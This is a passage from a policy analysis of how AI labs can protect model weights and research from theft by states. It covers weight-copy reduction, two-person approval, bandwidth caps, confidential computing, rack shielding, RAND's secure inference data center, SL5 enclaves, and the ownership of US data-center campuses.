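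Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets public security targets based on what a model can do. The April version introduced a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. An earlier revision called for SL4 once a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, as iTnews reported in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. These targets are weaker evidence of present security than a list of working controls, but they may matter soon. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and under Google's framework, a lab that reached that point would need SL4 in whatever data halls it had.

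### Fewer copies, two approvals, approved code

One of the most useful retrofits is to keep fewer copies of the weights. Copies pile up as a lab trains, studies and serves a model, so security staff start by searching the company's storage for every copy. They choose a few approved locations, move what the company still needs there, delete the rest, and set other storage to block weight files. They then have to keep searching, because people make new copies for good reasons and forget about them.

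Every later control costs less when there are fewer places to guard. Stray copies of the weights can also undo much more sophisticated defenses. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic noted in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a company can protect a running model with special hardware and still lose the weights through an insecure backup.

Requiring a second person's approval limits who can use the remaining copies. At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to weights proves their identity with a physical security key, gives a reason, and waits for a second person to authorize the request. The permission expires after a limited time. An attacker who steals one person's login or bribes one person therefore doesn't get the weights. Few permissions are active at any moment, so the people monitoring for suspicious behavior have less to watch.

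Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the two-person rule with cryptography at SL5, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person can unlock the weights alone. At least one of the two must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The general US government guidance they build on also recommends that organizations consider rotating the duty, which makes it harder for two colleagues to collude. The control still depends on the second person reading each request properly, which is hard to guarantee when that person is tired or has many requests to review.

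Approvals cover only people, but software reads model weights far more often than people do. The servers that run a model load its weights constantly without anyone requesting access, so a lab also has to control which programs can run on those servers.

An ordinary computer runs almost any program that it doesn't recognize as harmful. With *allow-listing*, it runs only approved programs. After reviewers approve a program, the system stores its digital fingerprint, a short number that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters even one character. Each time someone tries to start a program, the computer recalculates the fingerprint and blocks the program if the fingerprint isn't on the list. Some systems check a cryptographic signature instead. Either way, malware fails to start even when an employee clicks on it.

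Anthropic introduced allow-listing on employee devices, which blocks less sophisticated malware. It also tightened the rules for code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure. Programmers must cryptographically sign every change, named teams own the critical parts, and some changes need additional reviewers. Claude helps review routine changes so that these rules don't slow engineers down too much.

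A matching fingerprint proves that a program is the one reviewers approved, but the reviewers may have missed something. The 2024 backdoor aimed at a Linux login tool was hidden in a separate data-compression package, and a company that approved that package would have approved the backdoor. Interpreters, such as Python, are programs that carry out whatever instructions a person types, so allowing one allows nearly everything unless the list covers the scripts too. The SL5 draft therefore bans interactive coding on the machines that hold protected weights and requires staff to test and sign all code before it goes there. AI researchers work in interpreters all day, and an experiment that used to start in a minute would have to wait for testing and signing.

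### A cap on what can leave

An intruder who gets past all these controls and can read the weights still has to get them out, and they are very large. Anthropic considers outbound bandwidth limits the most unusual of its ASL-3 controls, because most companies' secrets are too small for such limits to help.

To limit outbound traffic, engineers first send everything leaving the protected zone through a few exits. They measure what normally goes out and ask which flows are necessary. They then limit the total rate, set alarms for unusual traffic, and lower the limit as they find ways to send less. Anthropic found that it had to learn how data was leaving its systems to do this, which improved its ability to detect intruders even before the limits became tight. It called its first limits preliminary, but expects them eventually to make it very hard to copy out the model weights before someone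 notices, even if an attacker has taken over much of the system.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit at SL5, so that it holds even if other defenses fail. An intruder with enough control over a system could change a software setting, but not the top speed of a physical device.

The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. The table compares one terabyte of weights (8 × 10¹² bits) with a 100-kilobyte research note (800,000 bits, or roughly 16,000 words of plain text).

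| Outbound limit | One terabyte of weights | A 100-kilobyte research note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | Less than a tenth of a second |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 8 seconds |
| 5 kbit/s | About 50 years | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy out the weights overnight. A limit of 10 megabits per second would give the security team nine days to notice the theft. At 100 kilobits per second, the thief would need to stay hidden for two and a half years, by which time the model would be old. Storing each number less precisely would shorten the theft, but this helps the thief less at lower limits. Shrinking the file to a quarter of its size would cut the time to less than eight months at 100 kilobits per second, while at 5 kilobits per second the theft would still take more than twelve years.

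The limit has to apply to all the exits together, since a thief could use them all at once, and it has to leave room for legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues state that the method assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and that a lab needs other controls where this is false. A public service can come close to breaking the assumption. A hypothetical service producing a million tokens a second would send out about 36 megabits of text each second, and a thief who could disguise weights as answers at that rate would have a terabyte in less than three days.

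The SL5 draft suggests that labs reduce the traffic by combining results before sending them, or by removing a model's intermediate reasoning and sending only the answer. Tight limits will probably always be easier in training and research clusters than in systems that serve customers. The draft leaves the thresholds to be set according to the model's size and the attacker.

The last column of the table shows that the cap protects model weights but not research insights. Even the slowest limit lets a complete research note out in under three minutes. Delaying the same note for a month would require cutting outbound traffic to about a third of a bit per second, which would make the system unusable.

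### Offices and staff

A lab can protect its insights only by limiting who learns them and who can overhear them, and most of that work happens in offices. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. Even the best-shielded data center would not have protected conversations in that room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some former employees weren't surprised, and that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022.

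In November, the *Financial Times* described how the large AI companies are changing their offices, citing a person familiar with each company's plans. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA, screens off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

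Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence community to watch its own staff, and told a newspaper that it vets personnel strictly and monitors for insider risk. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired 33 people for counterintelligence work so far in 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Part of the reason is in the company's filing with the US securities regulator, where it wrote that people have applied for jobs under false identities and that it expects more of them.

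These retrofits are quick, and a lab needs them wherever its computers are, because the same researchers would work on the models after a move to a new campus. How well they work is harder to judge. Hiring numbers measure effort rather than results, and a turnstile stops strangers but not a colleague whom an adversary has recruited. Tents also fall far short of the soundproof, windowless rooms in the SL5 draft. Researchers who are kept apart and can't discuss their work with colleagues will also miss ideas and repeat each other's mistakes.

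### Keeping weights encrypted while in use

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable. To run the model, though, a chip has to decrypt them, because methods for calculating directly on encrypted data are still far too slow for large models. At that point anyone who controls the server can potentially read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap, and it works roughly as follows:

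1. The lab stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. When a server starts, its hardware takes a fingerprint of each layer of software that loads, from the startup code to the program that will run the model.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprints with a secret of its own. The signed statement is an *attestation*, and software can't forge it.
4. The key service compares the attestation with the versions the lab has approved. If they match, it releases the key, but only into a protected area of the chip.
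5. The chip decrypts the weights inside that area. The operating system and the server's administrators can't read the memory there, and the hardware disables debugging tools that could expose it.

Confidential computing suits existing clusters particularly well because labs rent so much of their computing. It lets a lab put its weights in another company's data center and rely much less on the honesty of the people who run it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sell versions of it in their clouds. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) considers it a promising part of a security system, and notes that RAND strongly recommends it at SL4 and SL5 where it's available.

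AI accelerators are separate from the server's main processor, so the protection has to cover both. In the safest arrangement, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the rest of the server passes along data that it can't read. According to The Decoder, OpenAI once proposed something similar as one of six security measures, in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator and only authorized accelerators can decrypt them. In the alternative arrangement, the main processor decrypts the weights in its own protected area, encrypts them again and sends them to the accelerator. An attacker can then get the weights by breaking into either protected area.

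Current accelerators such as NVIDIA's Blackwell still rely on the main processor for part of this protection. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to block the server's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and to restore access only after encrypting its results.

The lack of any commercial guarantee against physical attacks is a serious gap because, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND requires such protection for confidential computing at SL4 and SL5. RAND also requires the chip to generate and keep the encryption key inside the protected area, and the lab to specify, audit and sign the code in advance. A lab can audit code in any building, but until manufacturers make chips that resist tampering, it has to rely on guards, locks and cameras to stop physical attacks.

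In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the accelerator's firmware checks that tasks arrive in an approved sequence. This is meant to stop a compromised server from leaking data by combining approved operations. The design also means the lab doesn't have to trust the main processor. Thiergart and colleagues consider the design promising but haven't settled whether such checks will work for everything labs need to do, including training.

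The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is narrower still. It covers only running trained models, and it leaves out the links between accelerators, even though a large model is split across many accelerators that constantly exchange weights and intermediate results. A lab that adopted it today would gain real protection against a compromised server or a snooping cloud administrator, but much less against someone with tools and an hour alone with the rack.

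### Shielding racks that are already running

Shielding seems to be the hardest protection to add later, so a cheap way to retrofit it would weaken the case for new buildings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed defenses that inspectors could add to an ordinary data center hall in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (May 2026). MIRI was studying how countries that had agreed to limit AI development could check each other's data centers. Inspectors could monitor the cables, but the owner might try to sneak data past them using signals that the equipment gives off.

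MIRI tries to guarantee that total leakage stays below a few kilobits per second, rather than to stop every leak. As with a bandwidth cap, the limit makes a large model slow to steal. At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years to leak.

The guarantee comes from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, a result in information theory about how much data a noisy channel can carry:

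C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the highest possible data rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is signal power divided by noise power. The formula holds however clever the attacker is, which makes it useful for defending against a state whose abilities are unknown. The defender can lower C by weakening the signal with metal shielding, adding random noise, or both.

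To limit C to 1% of B, the defender must keep log₂(1 + S/N) at or below 0.01, so S/N must be below about 0.007, or −22 decibels. Limiting a band one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second means C must be a millionth of B, which requires a ratio of about 0.0000007, or −62 decibels. The defender can reach that ratio by combining a metal enclosure with added noise. An enclosure that weakens the signal by 40 decibels would be enough if the noise were 22 decibels stronger than the original signal.

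The SL5 draft requires racks to have enclosures built to a National Security Agency specification. Tests indicate that some enclosures built to that specification weaken signals by 100 decibels between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz. MIRI doubts that this would be easy to achieve around AI racks, which need large openings for air, power and optical cable. Its example instead surrounds a group of eight racks with cheap sheet metal, puts bends in the openings, and uses noise to compensate for the weaker shielding. It also adds filters on the power cables, sensors to detect unexpected signals, and inspections.

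MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for each group of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, that is 0.1% to 0.5% of the equipment's price, and MIRI expects the total to stay below 1% of the cluster's cost. A lab could also install the enclosures one group at a time, which would be far less disruptive than shielding a whole room.

These figures come from a three-week survey, and nobody has built the design. MIRI calls the cost estimate a work in progress and assumes mass production for AI clusters worldwide. The power filters are the biggest uncertainty, because manufacturers now make most of them to order and by hand. The estimate also leaves out the cost of guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware.

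The setting matters even more than the cost. In MIRI's setting, the suspect is the site's owner, who has signed an agreement and loses if inspectors catch a single violation, so inspectors can rely on random checks. If one device in ten contained something forbidden, checking 22 at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one. A foreign intelligence service stealing from a lab might need only one tampered device among a thousand, which the same 22 checks would find about 2% of the time. It can also try again after each failure, and it still succeeds if the lab discovers the theft only after the weights are gone.

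The physical part of the design carries over better, because metal, filters and noise work the same way whoever the attacker is. A lab protecting its own hall also has some advantages over MIRI's inspectors, since it chooses the equipment and can open any rack without negotiating. But a leak of 5 kilobits per second would still expose a typical 256-bit encryption key in about a twentieth of a second. MIRI recommends building a prototype and having experts attack it before anyone relies on the design. A lab could build and test one around eight racks in a hall it already has.

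## The case for a small secure core inside a larger operation

Shielding eight racks costs far less than shielding a campus, and a lab that kept its weights on few enough machines might not need to shield much else. Some researchers therefore favor a compromise in which the lab gives its strongest protection to the few systems that handle the weights and less protection to its offices, ordinary clusters and business software.

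Universities already run something similar for sensitive research. Internet2's *Secure Research Environments Series* describes secure enclaves at North Carolina State, Vanderbilt, Cornell and the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Most of the operators keep their enclave as independent of the campus network as possible. Researchers enter through a remote desktop or an encrypted connection, so the strict rules don't have to cover their laptops, and the rest of the campus stays open. These enclaves probably wouldn't withstand a top-priority state operation, and SL5 rules out remote connections like these. But they show that a strict zone can operate inside a relaxed organization.

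A lab must gather its weights in one place before a secure core can protect them. Thiergart said in 2025 that labs still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though this was becoming less common. Gathering them could also help with arms control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests confining a model to the data center that trained it and perhaps a few others, so that inspectors could monitor everywhere it runs.

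### A data center that only runs finished models

RAND's secure inference data center (SIDC) is the strictest version of the idea. Because it only runs trained models, a lab could put one beside its existing clusters and keep training elsewhere. RAND designed it to protect the weights, the algorithms that run them, and the questions and answers that pass through. It combines partitions, diodes and a technique for exchanging messages between partitions.

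Partitioning means dividing the system into sections with one job each, so that an intruder who breaks into one section gains little in the others. An inference site divides naturally into one section that receives requests, a second that stores the weights and runs the model, and a third that releases answers. The software that reads outside requests is the most exposed, and it never needs access to the weights.

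Data diodes connect the sections. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and only a sensor at the other, so the receiving side has nothing to transmit with. Ordinary network connections run in both directions even when someone is only downloading a file, because the receiving computer keeps confirming what has arrived. Intruders use the return path to send out what they find. They can still send an attack in through a diode, but they can't get data back out through it.

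An inference site has to send answers, so it needs a way out as well as a way in. If it uses one diode for requests and another for answers, everything that leaves goes through a single channel that the operator can inspect and slow down. But the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so the system has to send everything with enough redundancy to repair errors, and some requests will still be lost. This is workable for a service whose users can wait and ask again, but not for a bank's website.

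The remaining danger is that a deliberately malformed message can exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. RAND proposes formally verifying the protocols that sections use to exchange data. Engineers state mathematically what a program must do, for instance "release the key only to a machine that has proved its identity". They then prove that the code does this for every possible input, not just the ones a tester thought to try, and a computer checks the proof.

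### From losses to circuits

In RAND's "concept-to-circuit" design process, designers start with the facility's purpose and work down to the hardware, using formal methods on the components that need the highest assurance. Comer and Young's March talk at MIT shows how a team can do the early part of this work.

Security teams often start with threats. They list what an attacker might do, add a control for each item, and assess the design they already have. Comer and Young's method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), starts with losses instead. Engineers developed it to prevent accidents in complex systems. After pruning the design, the team defines how each controller must behave, then refines the result and repeats. A controller is anything that makes a decision, such as a guard, a program or a locked valve.

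Suppose the unacceptable loss is that an outsider obtains the weights. One constraint that follows is that no path out of the weight section may carry more than a certain amount of data per day. The component that releases answers must then count what it sends and stop at the limit. An intruder could alter a program that did the counting, so the designers might use a simple circuit that nobody can reprogram. The team can then explain why the circuit is there by tracing it back to the loss it is meant to prevent.

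The same reasoning can remove whole categories of equipment. If users can tolerate delay, the site doesn't need a permanent network connection or the firewall, monitoring and patches that go with it. Comer and Young found it useful to think of the data center as a factory that takes in materials and ships a product. They also found that the refinement stayed accurate only when subject-matter experts took part, so a lab couldn't leave the exercise to a consultant working from a template.

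### How much a proof is worth

Formal verification was once so slow that hardly anyone used it outside aircraft, chips and cryptography. Galois' *High Voltage*, a project that RAND's Center on AI, Security and Technology conceived and funded, is an attempt to speed it up with AI. Two teams are using different proof tools to verify the same code, about 1,200 lines in the Linux version of WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections. Those lines handle the opening exchange, in which two computers prove who they are and agree on keys. The teams aim to cut person-years of work to person-days, and have promised either a machine-checked proof or a detailed account of where the tools and the AI fell short.

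Twelve hundred lines is tiny for AI software, but it's about the right size for a gate between two sections of an SIDC. Probably the best technical argument for a small core is that a lab can hope to prove things about every exchange in a system that has only a few simple ones, while no one is likely to prove anything comparable about a whole research cluster soon. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), RAND published a study in June 2026 of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on.

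*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* notes that a proof shows that code matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. For example, a team could prove that a gate releases only well-formed English text, but a thief inside could still leak pieces of the weights by hiding them in the choice of words. A verified gate therefore still needs a limit on how much passes through it.

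### What the SIDC gives up

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. Limited connectivity rules out much of what people now do with AI, such as running agents that browse the web and execute code on other machines. Fixed software prevents operators from switching to a better model or a faster program as soon as it appears. Restricted access slows repairs, which a hall full of accelerators always needs.

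RAND recommends the SIDC for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. National security fits well because intelligence agencies that would query a model about classified material already work in sealed rooms and tolerate old software. Emergency response fits less well, at least if the service allows as much delay as the one Comer and Young sketched, though responders may care a great deal that nobody has tampered with the answers. A pilot would let a lab learn how the restrictions affect its work before it subjects anything important to them.

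RAND also says that operators can implement the design today with proven technologies. This is consistent with its 2024 judgment that nobody could yet achieve SL5, because the SIDC has a much easier job than an AI company. A company has to train, study and sell models, while the SIDC only has to answer questions, and its operators can refuse to do anything that would make it harder to defend. Militaries and power plants have used data diodes for years, and partitioning is older still. But these parts have not yet been proven together in one building. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim that the design can work rests on engineering judgment until somebody builds an SIDC.

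### Shrinking the core to a single device

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further with a *secure weight module*, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing with them inside a tamper-resistant boundary. It would have no operating system and would accept only a handful of commands, such as "run the model on this text". The industry leaders and officials consulted for the paper ranked it eighth in importance among the AI security projects considered.

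The module's appeal is again that there is less to defend. Even the best confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromises any one of them can expose the weights. In the module, the memory for weights would be writable only once, and fixed pathways would keep weight data out of the area that holds inputs and outputs. A chip with so few functions might also be simple enough to verify formally, which is likely impractical for a general-purpose processor.

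Gekker and colleagues expect the full module to take several years. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states would alone take 18 months to four years. The module also wouldn't stop distillation, in which people ask the model questions and train another model on the answers. It could return less detail, add noise to its answers or watch for suspicious patterns of questions, but Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem for many uses. Gekker and two of the other researchers work at Irregular, which sells security services to AI labs, although the module isn't the part of the agenda that would most obviously bring it business.

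The extreme version of this approach is a chip with one model built permanently into its circuits. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls such chips theoretically possible but extremely restrictive, and notes that the architecture of frontier models keeps changing. Taalas now makes them. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), they produce about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU. The speed may attract buyers, but the chips offer little protection against a state, because anyone who steals one has a working copy of the model, and the factory needs the weights to make it.

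### Two networks in the SL5 draft

If the core only runs finished models, the lab has to train its next one somewhere else. The SL5 draft standard tries to cover the whole life of a model, so its core has to support more kinds of work. Thiergart and colleagues use the term *covered model* for any model that a lab has decided needs SL5 protection. Under the draft, all training, fine-tuning and inference of covered models happens inside Weight Enclaves, as does mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a model's internal calculations mean.

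The rest of the SL5 Network is for work that needs no direct access to those weights. Researchers write code and run less sensitive models there, and AI systems run experiments in confined environments with few privileges. The two tiers differ most in which code they accept. Enclaves accept only tested and signed code, but the confined environments may run code that has not been through full human review, because a covered model doing AI research might write thousands of experiments a day, too many for people to review.

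In the draft, the wider network outside the core has its own air gap, and all of its equipment sits in Red Zones. Its software rules are looser than the core's, but its physical protection is nearly the same. One reason is that Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model, and a core built only around weights wouldn't protect those.

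Remote offices belong to the wider network. A researcher in San Francisco would work in a Red Zone there and connect to the main site through the paired encryption devices that the draft requires on every link. They could send signed code to an enclave or query a covered model, but they couldn't open the weights.

Staffing those offices could be awkward. Under the current draft, only people with the highest of five vetting levels, which it describes as meant for custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Taken literally, this means every researcher in the San Francisco office would need that clearance or a constant escort who has it. Thiergart and colleagues may well loosen this in a later version, since the outer tier is meant to let ordinary research continue. In a zone that operates around the clock, the two-person rule alone requires 336 person-hours a week, or at least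 nine full-time staff before allowing for holidays.

### One enclave, one site

Each Weight Enclave has to stay within a single facility. A lab may have several enclaves in different places, but it may not connect them directly over a network. Data too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted disks.

The rule follows from how large models train. In the usual method, groups of accelerators each process different data, then pool their proposed corrections to the weights, called gradients, before taking the next step. Each weight has its own correction, so each exchange is roughly as big as the model. A link between two cities that is fast enough for this traffic could also carry the weights to a thief, and a bandwidth cap low enough to prevent the theft would also prevent the training. At 100 kilobits per second, a single exchange for a one-terabyte model would take two and a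 half years. MIRI relies on the same fact to make secret training across several sites impractical.

Researchers have found ways to exchange corrections less often. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes the best-known one, DiLoCo, in which each group trains alone for, say, 100 steps and then shares its combined result. This cuts traffic about a hundredfold, which helps a lot on a fast link but hardly at all under a cap this tight, because each exchange still takes years.

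A courier who carries a terabyte between two sites every day moves data at an average of 93 megabits per second, over 900 times the rate of the capped link. Thiergart and colleagues mention this as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, with the sites exchanging gradients once a day. If a training step took 30 seconds, each site would take 2,880 steps between deliveries, almost 30 times as many as in the DiLoCo example. The sites' models would drift apart in the meantime, and it isn't clear how much of the training would survive merging them. Every trip would also put valuable data at risk. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across sites may prove infeasible under the rule.

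So a lab that wants to train a covered model needs one site big enough for the whole run. The core is then small in the amount of software it runs and the number of people allowed inside, but it could contain most of the lab's accelerators.

### Preparing now and switching later

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to switch to working this way within six months of deciding to, but doesn't expect them to work this way yet. Under the national program that Nevo proposed, the United States would likewise prepare for SL5 and use it only if it became strategically important.

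Keeping SL5 as an option makes commercial sense because a lab can spend the money early and put off the research slowdown until the threat justifies it. Walls, chips and vetting are one-time costs, mostly financial. The enclave rules slow research for as long as they apply, so a lab that was the only one to adopt them in 2027 would fall behind its competitors.

The switch can take six months only if the lab has already finished the slow work on halls, chips and suppliers, and vetted enough custodians to staff every zone. The remaining work is mostly decisions and software. The lab would find and delete stray copies of the weights, move the rest into enclaves, cut the external connections, enforce the lists of approved programs, and lower the outbound limit until things start to break.

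Six months seems plausible for a lab that has practiced the switch, but optimistic for one whose training code has never run without an internet connection. That lab would discover all its hidden dependencies on outside services at once, probably during the emergency that prompted the switch. A lab could reduce this risk by running one real project a year in an enclave, and a small inference site like RAND's would be a natural place to start. The plan also requires somebody to recognize when to switch. A state that wants the weights has every reason to steal them beforehand, and a lab that switches because it has discovered a theft is too late to protect the stolen model.

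### Following a fine-tuning run through the rules

A small core is well suited to running a finished model because the weights and software stay the same and the answers are short. Changing a model inside the core is much harder. Gekker and colleagues note that current work on confidential computing mostly covers inference, although training handles equally sensitive material. The Foundation for American Innovation also found that the most commonly used security standards were not designed for AI training.

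Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further to teach it a new skill, is a good test because labs do it constantly. Suppose a researcher in the San Francisco office wants to use 50,000 worked examples from an outside contractor to make a covered model better at fixing software bugs. The numbers below are invented, but the rules come from the draft.

The training examples arrive in a staging area physically separate from the lab's internal systems, because an adversary could have planted some to teach the model a hidden behavior. Automated detectors scan all of them, with stricter thresholds for training data than for less risky material. People then review the flagged examples, or at least a sample. If the detectors flag 1% and each example takes two minutes, reviewing all the flagged examples takes about 17 hours. Examples that pass might still be poisoned, because nobody yet knows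 how to reliably detect poisoned data designed by a capable state.

The researcher writes the training program in the wider network and tries it on a smaller, less sensitive model, almost as usual. The program must then be tested and signed before it can enter the enclave. The same goes for all code that runs on the accelerators, including the small programs that perform each mathematical operation. AI software often regenerates those small programs when a researcher changes the calculation, so a minor edit can create a new batch to test and sign. The order of the operations needs checking too, and nobody knows yet whether such checks will work for fine-tuning.

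**Permission.** Two people approve the run, which takes minutes if both are at their desks.

A run inside the enclave goes at close to full speed because the weights are already there and the accelerators exchange data over encrypted links that never cross the boundary. The researcher loses very little as long as nothing goes wrong.

Fine-tuning runs usually crash at some point, for example because a batch of examples is too long for the memory. In an ordinary cluster, the researcher logs into the machine, changes a line and restarts within five minutes. In an enclave, the researcher gets an error message through the boundary, guesses at the cause, and sends a corrected program back through testing and signing. If that takes four hours, ten corrections take 40 hours instead of 50 minutes. A run that holds 10,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each would waste $80,000 during every wait, unless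 the lab had other signed work ready to run.

To find out whether the model improved, the researcher has it attempt 10,000 test problems. If each answer is 2,000 tokens long, the answers take two hours to leave the enclave at 100 kilobits per second. Including the model's reasoning brings the total to 20,000 tokens per problem, which takes 20 hours to send. Sending only summary scores works when the researcher knows what to measure, but they can't explain an odd score if the reason is in text they weren't able to read.

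These delays mostly don't depend on a job's length, so they matter more for short jobs. Two days of screening and signing lengthen a three-week training run by about a tenth. They also turn a one-hour experiment into a two-day one, and labs learn much of what they know from experiments that short. Labs under pressure would be tempted to create a faster route for urgent fixes, and an intruder would look for it.

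Interpretability research is the worst case. It studies the numbers inside a model as the model processes text. A hypothetical model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, generates two megabytes for every token. The numbers from a single page of 1,000 tokens would take 44 hours to cross the boundary, so the analysis has to happen inside. But researchers in this field work by probing a model, seeing something strange and probing again, which the ban on interactive sessions prevents.

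AI could shorten some of these waits. If a model can test and review a change in ten minutes, most of a four-hour wait disappears, and labs that already use AI to review routine code would want to use it here. But attackers could then target the reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues warn about malicious code written to fool AI reviewers. A state that learned to write such code could get its own program signed and into the enclave, so faster review would weaken the control that makes the enclave worth having.

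### The copies that customers use

The public cannot reach anything in the SL5 Network, so a lab that sells access to a covered model has to run copies of it outside. Because those copies have the same weights as the ones in the enclave, a thief will target them however secure the core is.

A lab could get around this in a few ways, each with drawbacks. It could keep its best model for internal use, as Anthropic does with Model 2, and sell weaker ones. It could serve selected customers from something like an SIDC and accept the delays. It could also treat the public service as a second core with its own bandwidth limits and confidential computing, secured to a level somewhat below SL5, which is roughly where the labs' current hardening work is heading.

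Location raises the same issue, because a lab's public service may run in many countries. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that governments should ask which assets and workloads can go in which jurisdictions, and on what conditions, instead of whether frontier AI should ever go abroad. A lab could answer that fairly easily for a model kept only in its secure core, but for a model it also serves from a dozen countries, the answer depends on the least secure site.

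## What the campuses announced since 2024 provide

Many of the halls where labs train and serve their models are only a year or two old, so if new construction brought strong security with it, the labs would already be well on the way to resisting attacks by states. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images and permits, tracks 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, compared with New York City's peak demand of about 11 gigawatts. The group measures power, chips and cost rather than security, but it also records who controls each site, what stood there before and when work began, all of which affect how much protection the builders could have included.

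The table covers the main American campuses. The company that owns the chips usually rents them to the lab that uses them.

| Campus | Chip owner | User | Building or site | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | New buildings | First phase running since September 2025 |
| Abilene expansion, Texas | Microsoft | Microsoft (likely) | New buildings | Land clearing began November 2025; first building due September 2027 |
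| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | Former Electrolux building | Conversion began April 2024; running by August 2024 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Existing building, with new construction beside it | Work began February 2025; running since about October 2025 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Project Rainier) | Amazon | Anthropic | New buildings | Land clearing began February 2024; running since about June 2025 |
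| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | New buildings | Land clearing began December 2024; first phase due January 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | New buildings | Land clearing began July 2023; running since April 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | Built by the developer QTS | Running |
| Lake Mariner, New York | AI XPV Platform | Anthropic (likely) | Former coal plant | Partly running |
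| Theseus (sites not yet named) | Not disclosed | Anthropic | New buildings | Announced August 2026 |

### Several companies behind one fence

Few of these campuses belong entirely to the lab whose models run there. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion project by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, and Crusoe constructs the buildings, according to Robb's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (2025). Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Three different companies may therefore be responsible for the fence, the server firmware and the handling of the weights.

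Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven American sites with six developers. Under the plans announced in 2025, SoftBank will own the hardware at two sites and Oracle at the other five. If OpenAI decided next year to add shielded halls and filtered power, it would have to agree on the changes with each developer and settle who pays. It would have a good deal of leverage, best used before anyone signs a contract, because the seven sites total more than 9 gigawatts and few developers could easily replace a tenant of that size.

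Investors also own some of the new infrastructure. The private-credit firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of the Hyperion project, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's newest venture, Theseus Infrastructure, will develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Macquarie (2026), the Australian financial group, announced that funds it manages will own the platform together with GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. These owners earn rent and don't lose a model if a state steals it, so a lab that wants protection against state attackers will probably have to specify it and pay for it. An equity stake doesn't by itself give an investor access to the data hall, but a careful tenant would want the lease to rule out that access explicitly, especially when one of the investors belongs to a foreign government.

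The tenants also change. According to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, Microsoft took over the neighboring site after OpenAI and Oracle dropped their plan to expand Abilene. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, set up Colossus 1 to train its own models, and two years later Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's capacity. Anthropic intended the extra computing to serve Claude subscribers, according to xAI, so copies of Claude's weights run on a competitor's machines.

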